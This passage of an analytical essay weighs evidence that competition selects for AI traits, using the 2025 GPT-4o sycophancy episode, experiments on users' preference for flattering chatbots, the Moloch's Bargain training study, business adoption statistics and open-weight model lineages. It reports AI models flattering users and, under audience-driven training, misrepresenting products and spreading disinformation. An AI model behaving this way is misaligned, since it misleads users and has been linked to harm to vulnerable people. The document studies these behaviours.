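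Copying can also spread good practices. Anthropic says in its account of the new policy that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first one, and GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have done so. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When new recruits have chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know, and he says those companies then take more interest in it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz objects that racing at the frontier to set an example also leads others to race there. He adds that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

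Those who revived selection arguments mostly wrote about populations larger than the group of leading developers. Christiano wrote about policies in training and anything that seeks influence. Critch wrote about companies throughout the economy, though his term "competitive pressure" covers both racing and selection. Hendrycks, Harris, and Lo and Zhao all wrote about populations of AIs, and in Hendrycks's argument the developers select among those AIs as breeders would.

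Anthropic's decision therefore supports his premise that competition leads developers to loosen their standards, although the later pauses limit that support. The decision provides no evidence about which traits then spread among the AIs.

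## The GPT-4o sycophancy episode and selection by users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model too flattering. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem. The episode resembles the example of the flattering assistants, but in this case the company and its employees have described how the flattery arose.

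### How the flattery got in

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates a ChatGPT model. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal answers. Then they use reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score answers on qualities such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal gets.

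The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and several other changes had each looked useful alone, but together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A modest change in the weights given to reward signals can make a flattering answer outscore a plain one. Suppose the main signal scores the plain answer 10 and the flattering one 8, while the signal from users' thumbs ratings scores them 5 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the plain answer wins by 9.0 to 8.2. If its weight falls to 60%, the flattering answer wins by 8.4 to 8.0.

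OpenAI did not publish its real weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams concluded they had given too much weight to conversations that users liked.

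The update was the product of selection as well as training. Engineers made many versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. A version that staff called HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure inside the company.

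HH also did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. The only warning came from people who tried the model by hand. Members of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off and was too eager to prolong conversations and validate the user. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April.

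Users complained immediately. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. On Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, the version from late March and one of the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just called too sycophantic. GG's flattery survived partly because OpenAI wanted to keep the version's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Biologists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome. OpenAI had removed the obvious flattery and kept a milder form, much as the subtle flatterers in the earlier example escape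 correction.

### Training, release and the market

Selection could have acted during training, in OpenAI's choice of which version to release, or in users' choices among competing products. The April episode is good evidence about OpenAI's choice of version but weak evidence about users' choices among products.

Rewarding a flattering answer in training makes the model more likely to give similar answers, but it doesn't change the number of copies of that model or any other. Training produced the variants that OpenAI later chose among.

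OpenAI's choice of version fits the Lewontin conditions well. The candidates differed, each inherited most of its behaviour from the existing GPT-4o, and HH went from a small test group to all ChatGPT users while the others were not released. Because people made the choice, this was domestication by Boudry and Friederich's test. However, OpenAI was selecting for approval and return visits and got flattery unintentionally, even though its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

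The full rollback was also domestication, and OpenAI began it just three days after finishing the release. If every harmful trait were as easy to notice and reverse, correction would easily outpace selection. HH was an easy case because its flattery was absurd. OpenAI withdrew HH before anyone could see whether ordinary users would tire of it. The people in the A/B tests had liked it, and those who complained loudest may not have been typical.

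The April episode provides almost no evidence about users moving between products. OpenAI made HH the default, so users didn't have to choose it, and the company has published no figures on how many people switched to ChatGPT or left it because of HH.

ChatGPT's total audience doesn't settle the matter either. It grew from 500 million weekly users in April 2025 to 700 million in August, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the updates of early 2025 increased usage. But the audience kept growing after OpenAI switched to a less flattering default model in August, reaching 800 million later that year and 1 billion by 2026. Flattery may have sped up the growth, but these totals can't show whether it did.

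### The return of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 as ChatGPT's new, less flattering default and removed GPT-4o without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression and had a warmth that felt human. Within three days of the release, Altman had promised to bring GPT-4o back.

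Altman reversed his decision as customers were cancelling subscriptions, Ticong (2025) reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. He said OpenAI would track usage to decide how long to keep the old model, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI to Bring Back GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash*. Soon afterwards, the company returned GPT-4o to the standard menu for every paying user and promised plenty of notice before any future removal, VentureBeat reported.

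The protest over GPT-4o's removal is a poor measure of the demand for flattery, because people objected for several reasons. Some had built their work around GPT-4o. Others found GPT-5 "dumber", or suspected that OpenAI was sending their questions to cheaper models. Even those who missed GPT-4o's personality may have missed its warmth more than its praise.

But the protest influenced what OpenAI built next. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. He wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, and he linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The following January, OpenAI (2026) wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. That month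 it also made GPT-5.2's default personality more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, and users protested again, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Fortune*. By then, only 0.1% of users chose it each day. That figure understates its appeal, because only paying subscribers could choose a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If 5% of users had been able to choose, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice.

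GPT-4o had nearly gone out of use, but OpenAI had copied part of what people liked about it into its successors. In terms of the Lewontin conditions, a trait can be retained even when the system that carried it disappears. This copying is the best evidence from the episode that customers' power to leave affects which traits developers reproduce. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had said how many people cancelled and where they went, and if anyone could tell how much of the flattery came back with the warmth.

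### Whether people prefer to be flattered

Experiments can separate the effects of flattery from those of everything else that changed in August 2025. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how common flattery was. They gave 11 leading models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, using only posts whose writers other readers had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

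They then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. People who talked to the sycophantic version rated its answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also more convinced afterward that they had been right, and less willing to make amends. *Science* published an expanded version of the study (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

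In the live experiment, however, the researchers had told the other version of the assistant to treat the user's behaviour as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so the comparison was not with an impartial assistant. It is unsurprising that people preferred approval to condemnation, and their saying they would use the chatbot again doesn't show that they would return to it.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly about a personal problem with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging version of the same model, without telling them which was which. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one. The other two averaged 22.7%, so people chose the sycophantic version about 2.4 times as often as the average alternative. If developers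 copied assistants in those proportions, they would have to correct about 58% of the sycophantic copies to keep sycophancy from becoming more common.

In another of their studies, people used an assigned version in 12 sessions over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic version felt increasingly understood by it and kept rating its conversations as more helpful. They also became slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people using the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But about 84% of the participants who used an AI finished every session, and the share did not differ significantly between versions. The researchers paid participants to come back, which would hide a modest difference in loyalty.

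Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) provides the most direct evidence against a runaway process. They had about 1,500 people make ten decisions each, on matters such as investing money, sharing it with a stranger or estimating a tax bill. Before some decisions, people talked to a chatbot designed to be about as sycophantic as ChatGPT, and before others they talked to one with an extra instruction to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. Of the arguments the first chatbot raised, 62% supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the second.

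People found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this difference is statistically weak. The researchers carried out some people's choices, so their answers had consequences. The same people preferred GPT-5.2 to GPT-4o by 5.6 points, so they did distinguish between chatbots.

The two results are compatible if people like some flattery but not too much. Ibrahim and colleagues removed affirming language from the neutral version, so they compared flattery with almost none. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a normal amount of flattery with more. The topic of conversation may also matter, because people probably want reassurance about a failing friendship more than about a tax estimate.

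If appeal peaks at a moderate level of flattery, selection will push assistants towards that level and then hold them there. Suppose that equal numbers of assistants are plain, mildly flattering and gushing, and that developers copy the mildly flattering ones 1.2 times as often as the others. After ten rounds, about 76% will be mildly flattering. Selection has been strong, but average flattery hasn't changed, because the plain and gushing assistants have declined at the same rate. The covariance between flattery and fitness in the Price equation is zero throughout.

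Real models show something similar. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Every model raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones, but sycophancy has shown no significant trend since 2024. Selection that has reached its peak would produce this pattern, but so would similar training across companies without any selection.

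### Models trained to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, examined how competing for an audience during training changes a model. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 characters, who each compared two messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In some runs they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message.

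Training made both models more persuasive in nearly every test but less honest in most, despite instructions to stay truthful. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. After Llama learned to predict customers' thoughts, its pitches beat the untrained model's 55.9% of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention that material. For Qwen's social media posts, the win rate rose to 57.5% and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%.

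El and Zou checked the sales result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. They were about 1.28 times as likely to choose the trained version as the untrained one, slightly more than the 1.2-fold advantage in the flattery example.

Misrepresentation can't explain most of this advantage. Training added about one misleading pitch per 300 but raised Llama's wins by about six per 100 contests. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, misrepresentation would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. The true share may be larger, because the probe caught false statements better than vague puffery. On social media, the extra disinformation could account for at most about two-fifths of Qwen's gain, but Llama's posts became more popular while their disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%. Persuasiveness and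 dishonesty often rose together in these experiments, but an honest model could apparently have gained most of the benefit.

The abstract makes the trade-off look stronger than the detailed results do. It pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but these figures come from different models, Llama and Qwen respectively. The percentages for harm are also relative increases, often from a low starting point.

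Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena run a similar contest with real voters, so a developer can raise a model's rank by tuning it for whatever wins votes. In April 2025, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation took second place. The version Meta released for download ranked far lower on the same leaderboard. The tuning evidently won votes, but people could not download and copy the tuned version, so its high rank did little to spread it.

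### Harm, correction and timing

Selection for flattery matters to AI risk only if flattery harms people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries learned of almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while they were talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died, and nine ended up in hospital. By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful death lawsuits. These cases don't show how many people would have had a crisis without ChatGPT.

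For most users the effect may be much milder, or even the opposite. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together after talking to the ordinary, sycophantic chatbot than people who decided alone. Of 249 experts they asked to predict the result, 82% expected the two groups to move further apart. The chatbot still gave people facts and counterarguments, and people seem to have allowed for its bias. More sycophancy weakened this benefit.

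Some users notice flattery and discount it on their own. In posts collected by *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), people complained that ChatGPT's feedback became meaningless once it would validate any position. Others valued the support. Flattery makes an assistant less reliable for the first group and gives them a reason to leave, which reduces the advantage of flattering assistants.

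Developers have also done more to correct sycophancy since April 2025. OpenAI added it to its pre-release tests and said it would hold back a model over its behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and a team from Common Sense Media and Stanford found it better at detecting signs of mental illness. Lawsuits give companies another reason to correct their models, as they did for the airlines in Boudry and Friederich's comparison. But the flat trend across 102 models suggests that these efforts have not yet made models less sycophantic overall, and the Code Orange memo is a reminder that a company can lose users by correcting its models.

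The April episode is evidence for differential fitness, the premise for which Hendrycks had offered the least direct support. OpenAI released a more flattering version of GPT-4o because users approved of it, despite the doubts of its own specialists. But this happened two years after Hendrycks's paper, so it can't have caused the revival of selection arguments in 2023. A researcher had already identified the risk of sycophancy in 2021, and Anthropic was testing for it a year later, but that work concerned how models behave and did not show that flattering models spread.

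The episode could still have kept the revival going, but *Moloch's Bargain*, which appeared six months later, shows little sign of that. El and Zou took their title from Alexander's 2014 essay, which Critch lists as a predecessor, and they cite the economists Arthur Pigou and Ronald Coase on costs that fall on other people. They don't cite Hendrycks, Christiano or Critch. Their experiment supports a premise of the selection argument, but they seem to have drawn more on economics and machine learning than on the writers who revived it.

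## Business adoption data and selection among firms

The argument that competition spreads AI applies to the businesses that use AI as well as to AI products. If Critch and Hendrycks are right, firms that hand work to AI outcompete firms that don't, so reliance on AI spreads regardless of what anyone prefers. Ordinary firms are a better test of this than the leading AI developers because there are millions of ordinary firms, and luck matters less in a large population.

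Statistics on business use of AI have become plentiful since 2023, and they all show a rise. But most of this rise seems to have happened without any firm losing out.

### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers 1.2 million businesses and goes to 200,000 of them every two weeks. About 20,000 replied to each round in late 2025, according to Allen's Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). From September 2023, the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks in "producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). In November 2025, the Bureau broadened the question to AI use "in any of its business functions", and the share jumped to about 18%. The new wording caused the jump, so the two series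 can't be joined.

Under the broader wording, the share rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to a table of Census results in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. An executive order then made the Bureau rename AI "Super Intelligence" in its questionnaire (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two surveys with the new name gave 24.2% and 25.0%, so the change does not seem to have confused many people.

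Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, reported that 19.95% of EU enterprises used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus firms slow to adopt AI despite steady improvement* (2025). Luxtoday's *20% of EU companies already use artificial intelligence* (2025) puts the share at 7.7% in 2021 and gives national figures for 2025 ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark.

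Eurostat asks about particular technologies instead of AI in general. Statistics Netherlands' *AI technologies* (2025) lists seven, including text mining, speech recognition, image recognition and service robots. A factory that has used image recognition for ten years therefore counts the same as an office that bought a chatbot last month. Eurostat leaves out businesses with fewer than ten people. Its 2024 survey also left out several sectors, including banking and insurance, according to Eurostat's notes reproduced in EU Reporter's *Artificial intelligence*. In the United States, finance is among the heaviest users of AI.

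Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and bill payment, measures AI adoption from payments rather than survey answers. It counts a business as an adopter in any month when the business pays for an AI product or service. By this measure, 56.8% of the businesses in Ramp's index had adopted AI in October 2026 (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

The index covers more than 85,000 businesses, but Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, points out that a payment doesn't prove that anyone used the product. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) warns that Ramp's customers tend to be early adopters of technology. The index also misses free tools and AI built into other software, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Despite these caveats, the same page describes the index as showing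 that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, which overstates what Ramp's customers can show. The index's trend also needs some care, because Ramp has revised its method, as it explains in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*

Much of the gap between 25% and 57% comes from which businesses each source counts. The Census Bureau gives every firm equal weight, and about 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees. In autumn 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, against 23% of the smallest firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms employed 32% of workers.

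Surveys of executives give even higher figures. In one November 2025 survey, American executives' answers implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Weighting by employment explains only part of the gap, since it raises the Census figure from 18% to just 32%. Allen suggests that people answering the Census survey may think only of substantial uses, and that senior executives may feel pressure to say their firms use AI.

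### Using AI and relying on it

A firm that used AI once in the past two weeks may not have handed any work over to it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their tasks, and 57% used it in three or fewer business functions. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

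European results are similar. In a survey the European Commission published in October 2026, 42% of small and medium-sized companies used AI or "algorithmic management", meaning software that helps managers assign work or judge performance. Most described their use as limited and experimental, and only 2% fully automated decisions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026).

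Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, looked for signs of AI agents working without people. Agents that needed no direction could work through the weekend, which would spread a firm's AI use more evenly over the week. In Ramp's data, AI use still falls sharply at weekends, as other business spending does. This suggests that people start most of the work, though agents may still do nearly all of it once someone has started them.

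Spending gives a rough idea of how rare heavy reliance on AI is. In October 2026, the median firm in Ramp's data spent $16.32 per employee on AI, about the price of a chatbot subscription. Among the top 1% of firms, the median was $10,200 per employee. At that rate, a firm spends about $122,000 a year per employee, as much as it pays many of its staff. If relying on AI means spending at roughly this level, only about one in a hundred of Ramp's customers, mostly venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, have the trait that selection is supposed to favour.

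### Separating selection from switching

Even a perfect measure of reliance on AI would not show that selection caused that reliance to spread. Suppose 20 of 100 equal-sized firms rely on AI. Over the next year, those 20 grow by 5% while the others don't grow, and by the end AI-reliant firms account for 30% of all activity.

If each firm starts with one unit of activity, the original 20 end the year with 21 of the 101 total units. Selection has therefore raised their share from 20% to 20.8%, a gain of 0.8 percentage points. But 30% of 101 is 30.3 units, so firms with the other 9.3 units must have begun relying on AI during the year. Their switching accounts for the remaining 9.2 points. Selection alone, at this rate, would take about 11 years to raise the share from 20% to 30%.

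This is the Price equation's split between selection and change during copying, with firms as the population. Economists split productivity growth in much the same way. Let $s_i$ be firm $i$'s share of activity and $p_i$ its productivity, with a prime marking the following year's values. Average productivity $P$ is the sum of $s_i p_i$ over all firms, and its change is

$$\Delta P = \sum_i (s_i' - s_i)\,p_i + \sum_i s_i'\,(p_i' - p_i).$$

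The first sum is the shift between firms, which is positive when more productive firms gain share. The second is the change within firms. If $p_i$ is 1 for a firm that relies on AI and 0 for one that doesn't, the first sum gives the 0.8 points in the example and the second gives the 9.2.

Many economists weight the changes within firms by the old shares instead of the new ones, which leaves a third term for firms that changed and grew at the same time. New firms and closures also need their own terms. Every version of the calculation requires each firm's AI use and size in two different years, which adoption rates don't provide.

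The Census figures allow a rough check on displacement. Because the Bureau counts each firm once, the adoption rate changes only when firms open, close, or start or stop using AI, not when an AI user doubles in size. If closures alone had raised the rate from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in October 2026, and every AI user had survived, about 36% of the firms that didn't use AI would have had to close in under a year, which would have been an economic disaster.

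New firms don't easily explain the rise either. If no firms closed and no existing firms started or stopped using AI, the rise would require nearly ten new firms for every 100 existing ones, and all of the new firms would have to use AI. Start-ups may account for some of the rise, since Allen mentions research that found a jump in the formation of AI-related businesses in 2023. But most new firms are small, and in October 2026 firms with one to four employees used AI at about the average rate.

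Firms' stated plans also point to switching. In late 2025, a little over 20% of American businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. TechInformed reports these figures from *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Firms' forecasts were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months and it grew by 14%. Because the recent rise closely matched existing firms' plans, displacement can explain little of it.

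Firms also seem to copy one another. Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, found that a company's investors are a better predictor of whether it uses AI than its industry is. Technology companies in California are also more likely to use AI than similar ones in New York. The only inherent reason he sees for this difference is that AI spreads through networks of people who know each other. Copying is a form of retention because it passes a practice from one firm to the next, but it doesn't require the copied firm to grow or the copying firm to replace another.

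### Whether adopters grow faster

The strongest evidence that AI users gain on other firms comes from the same study. Economists at Ramp and Revelio Labs, which collects workforce data, combined AI spending and employment records for more than 21,000 American firms. Firms that adopted AI increased their headcount by 10.2% over the following two years.

Heavy spenders produced all of this growth. The study counted a firm as a heavy spender if its AI spending per employee was in the top third during its first three months, which took only about $30 per employee per month. Lighter spenders had no statistically significant change in headcount. Growth began six to twelve months after adoption. Entry-level headcount at the heavy spenders rose by 12%.

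Growth of 10.2% in two years is about 5% a year, the same as in the example. But the adopters were already larger and growing faster than other firms, and more likely to have venture capital behind them. Suppose a start-up raises $20 million, buys its engineers the best coding agents and hires ten more people. The money causes both its AI spending and its headcount to rise. A firm that bought the same agents without the $20 million might not grow at all.

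The researchers compared adopters with a control group, which helps if the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. A delay before growth begins is also better explained by an effect of AI than by a hiring spree that started on the same day as the subscription. But neither point rules out a common cause, because firms that expect to grow may buy AI first and hire later.

Headcount is also an awkward measure of success here. In Critch's production web, the winning companies replace their workers, so a firm could take its rivals' customers while its headcount fell. The heavy adopters in Ramp's data were hiring, which is evidence that some AI-using firms are expanding, but not through the worker replacement that worried Critch.

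*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found a robust positive correlation between a firm's commercial performance and how widely it used AI. Firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in it, were also more likely to report that it had reduced employment, though only 2% of firms reported a reduction. The correlation with performance could arise because AI helps firms do well or because successful firms can afford to experiment. Yotzov and his co-authors also found that more productive firms were more likely to use AI, which would be true even if AI had no effect on productivity.

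Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, used European data from 2021 to 2025 and found that labour productivity was higher where more businesses used AI, especially image recognition and process automation. Her regressions include fixed effects, which remove differences that stay the same over time, such as a country's long-standing lead in productivity, but not causes that change over time, such as a surge of investment that pays for AI and new machinery together. Even if AI did raise productivity, aggregate figures can't show whether firms improved or whether productive firms took business from weaker ones.

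Several large surveys found that AI had almost no effect on employment or productivity. Nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues said that AI had not affected either at their firms over the previous three years. In a Census Bureau supplement that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 95.7% of firms reported that AI had not changed their employment over the previous six months, while 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Tabarrok notes that the answers were almost the same two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

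These answers don't prove that the effect is zero, because a manager would struggle to detect a 1% productivity gain among everything else that happened in three years, and many of the firms had barely started using AI. But if firms that didn't use AI were losing customers on a large scale to rivals that did, more firms should have reported that AI was changing how many people they employed.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judged that AI's effect on American productivity growth had been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably had causes older than generative AI. The economist Jason Furman was slightly more positive that November, writing in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that he believed AI had begun to raise productivity a little, but that the signs were "debatable and not large". He also estimated that data-centre construction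 and the accompanying stock market boom had raised US GDP by about 0.6%. That figure measures extra spending, so it has no bearing on whether firms that use AI outcompete others.

### How much displacement the data allow

Ramp's estimate gives a generous upper figure for selection. Firms using AI employed 32% of workers around the end of 2025. If AI caused all the extra growth, every AI user grew by 5% a year and other firms did not grow, that share would rise by about one percentage point in the first year. The share of firms using AI, which does not depend on how fast firms grow, rose by seven points in under eleven months. The two measures weight firms differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that AI spread mainly because firms switched to it rather than because its users outgrew other firms.

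Executives' forecasts imply much weaker selection. They expected AI to raise their firms' output by an average of 0.8% over the next three years. If that were AI users' only advantage over other firms, selection alone would take about 200 years to raise their share from 20% to 30%. The average includes firms that plan to make little use of AI, so heavy users may expect a larger gain. The forecasts also predate most of 2026's progress in AI. Even so, the advantage would have to be many times larger for selection to produce that change in a few years.

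The data suggest that firms imitate each other quickly but that, so far, few firms have been displaced. The evidence is weakest on displacement, because headcount at surviving firms doesn't show which firms closed or lost customers. In April 2026, Allen still listed AI's effect on competition between firms as a subject for future research.

Imitation could still spread reliance on AI against people's wishes. A firm may switch to AI because it expects to lose customers if it doesn't, just as AI developers may loosen their safety rules before any rival has overtaken them. We can't tell from the adoption surveys whether a firm switched for this reason or because its staff liked the software. The reason matters because a firm that adopted AI out of fear, unlike one that adopted it because it was useful, might welcome a rule that slowed everyone down. Firms can also switch back, at least while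 they still employ people who know how to do the work.

Adoption data can't have started the revival of selection arguments. The Census Bureau first asked its question about AI in September 2023, six months after Hendrycks published his paper. Eurostat had figures for 2021, when fewer than one in twelve EU enterprises used AI, but Critch and Hendrycks argued about firms mainly through stories. The later models by Harris and by Lo and Zhao concern competition among AIs, not among the businesses that use them.

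## Open-weight models and copying beyond developers' control

When OpenAI decided that its April 2025 update had made GPT-4o too flattering, it restored an earlier version for all ChatGPT users in about a day. It could do this because it controlled every copy. The developer of an open-weight model cannot replace every copy, because anyone can download the trained parameters, known as weights, and copy or alter them. The developer can publish an improved version, but nobody has to install it.

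The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer that releases a model's weights, rather than keeping the model closed, permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and that other people can remove its safeguards. Users also benefit, because they can run the model privately and no company can change or retire it. If the people who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o had had its weights, they could have kept using it.

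Losing control of some copies weakens correction across the whole population. In the earlier example, flattering assistants spread 1.2 times as fast as plain ones, and developers who retrained 20% of the flattering copies each round eventually eliminated flattery. If a random half of the copies in each round are on computers the developers can't reach, retraining covers only 10% of all flattering copies, and flattery settles at 40% of assistants.

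### From the LLaMA leak to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In February 2023, Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and offered its weights to researchers who applied for them. In early March, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta's takedown requests removed some later links, but not the copies people already had. Within weeks, researchers at Stanford had spent a few hundred dollars to train the smallest LLaMA to follow instructions, using answers from an OpenAI model.

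The leak showed how quickly outsiders could produce new variants of a model against its developer's wishes. Hendrycks published his paper the same month, but the leak can't have prompted his argument because he had started the paper months earlier.

At first, the models people could copy were much weaker than closed ones. Meta made Llama 2 available for download in July 2023. The research firm SemiAnalysis gave the largest version an average score of 39.9 across four benchmarks, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o.

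DeepSeek followed it in January 2025 with R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, released under a licence that allows almost any use. The company also released six smaller models, which started with the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama models and learned R1's way of reasoning by training on its answers.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag behind closed models on a common scale. It counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a score to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. In 2026, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 95 days behind, its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64, and Amazon's Ergo was 175. The lag showed no steady trend across these models.

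The lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases better weights. By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, still the best open-weight model, was 93 days behind, and Ergo, the best American one, was 177. Developers may have had private models at these levels earlier, which would make the real gap larger.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry found that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in October (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI's own tests of cyberattack skills put the gap at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can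 tune a model for public tests, or train on the questions by accident, so those tests may make open models look closer than they are. All of these estimates still imply that in less than a year, anyone will be able to copy and alter a model about as good as today's closed ones.

Giving up control of a model can also help it spread. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026, because it had run out of computing power. Releasing the weights let other organisations run the model on their own machines. A closed model can spread only as fast as its developer finds chips to run it, so openness itself may give a model an advantage.

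That advantage matters more when the open model is good. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot put the model online in October, shortly before releasing its weights, only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of the Lewontin conditions in real models. The researchers collected records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository of open-weight models. Many records name the model's parent, so the researchers could draw family trees.

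People make new models from old ones in several ways. Fine-tuning trains a model further. Quantization stores its parameters less precisely so that it runs on cheaper hardware. An adapter adds a small set of extra parameters, and a merge combines two or more models. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 descendants over five generations. Of the 18 models made directly from it, 5 were fine-tuned and 13 were quantized, and only 2 had descendants of their own. Some other model families run to nearly 40 generations.

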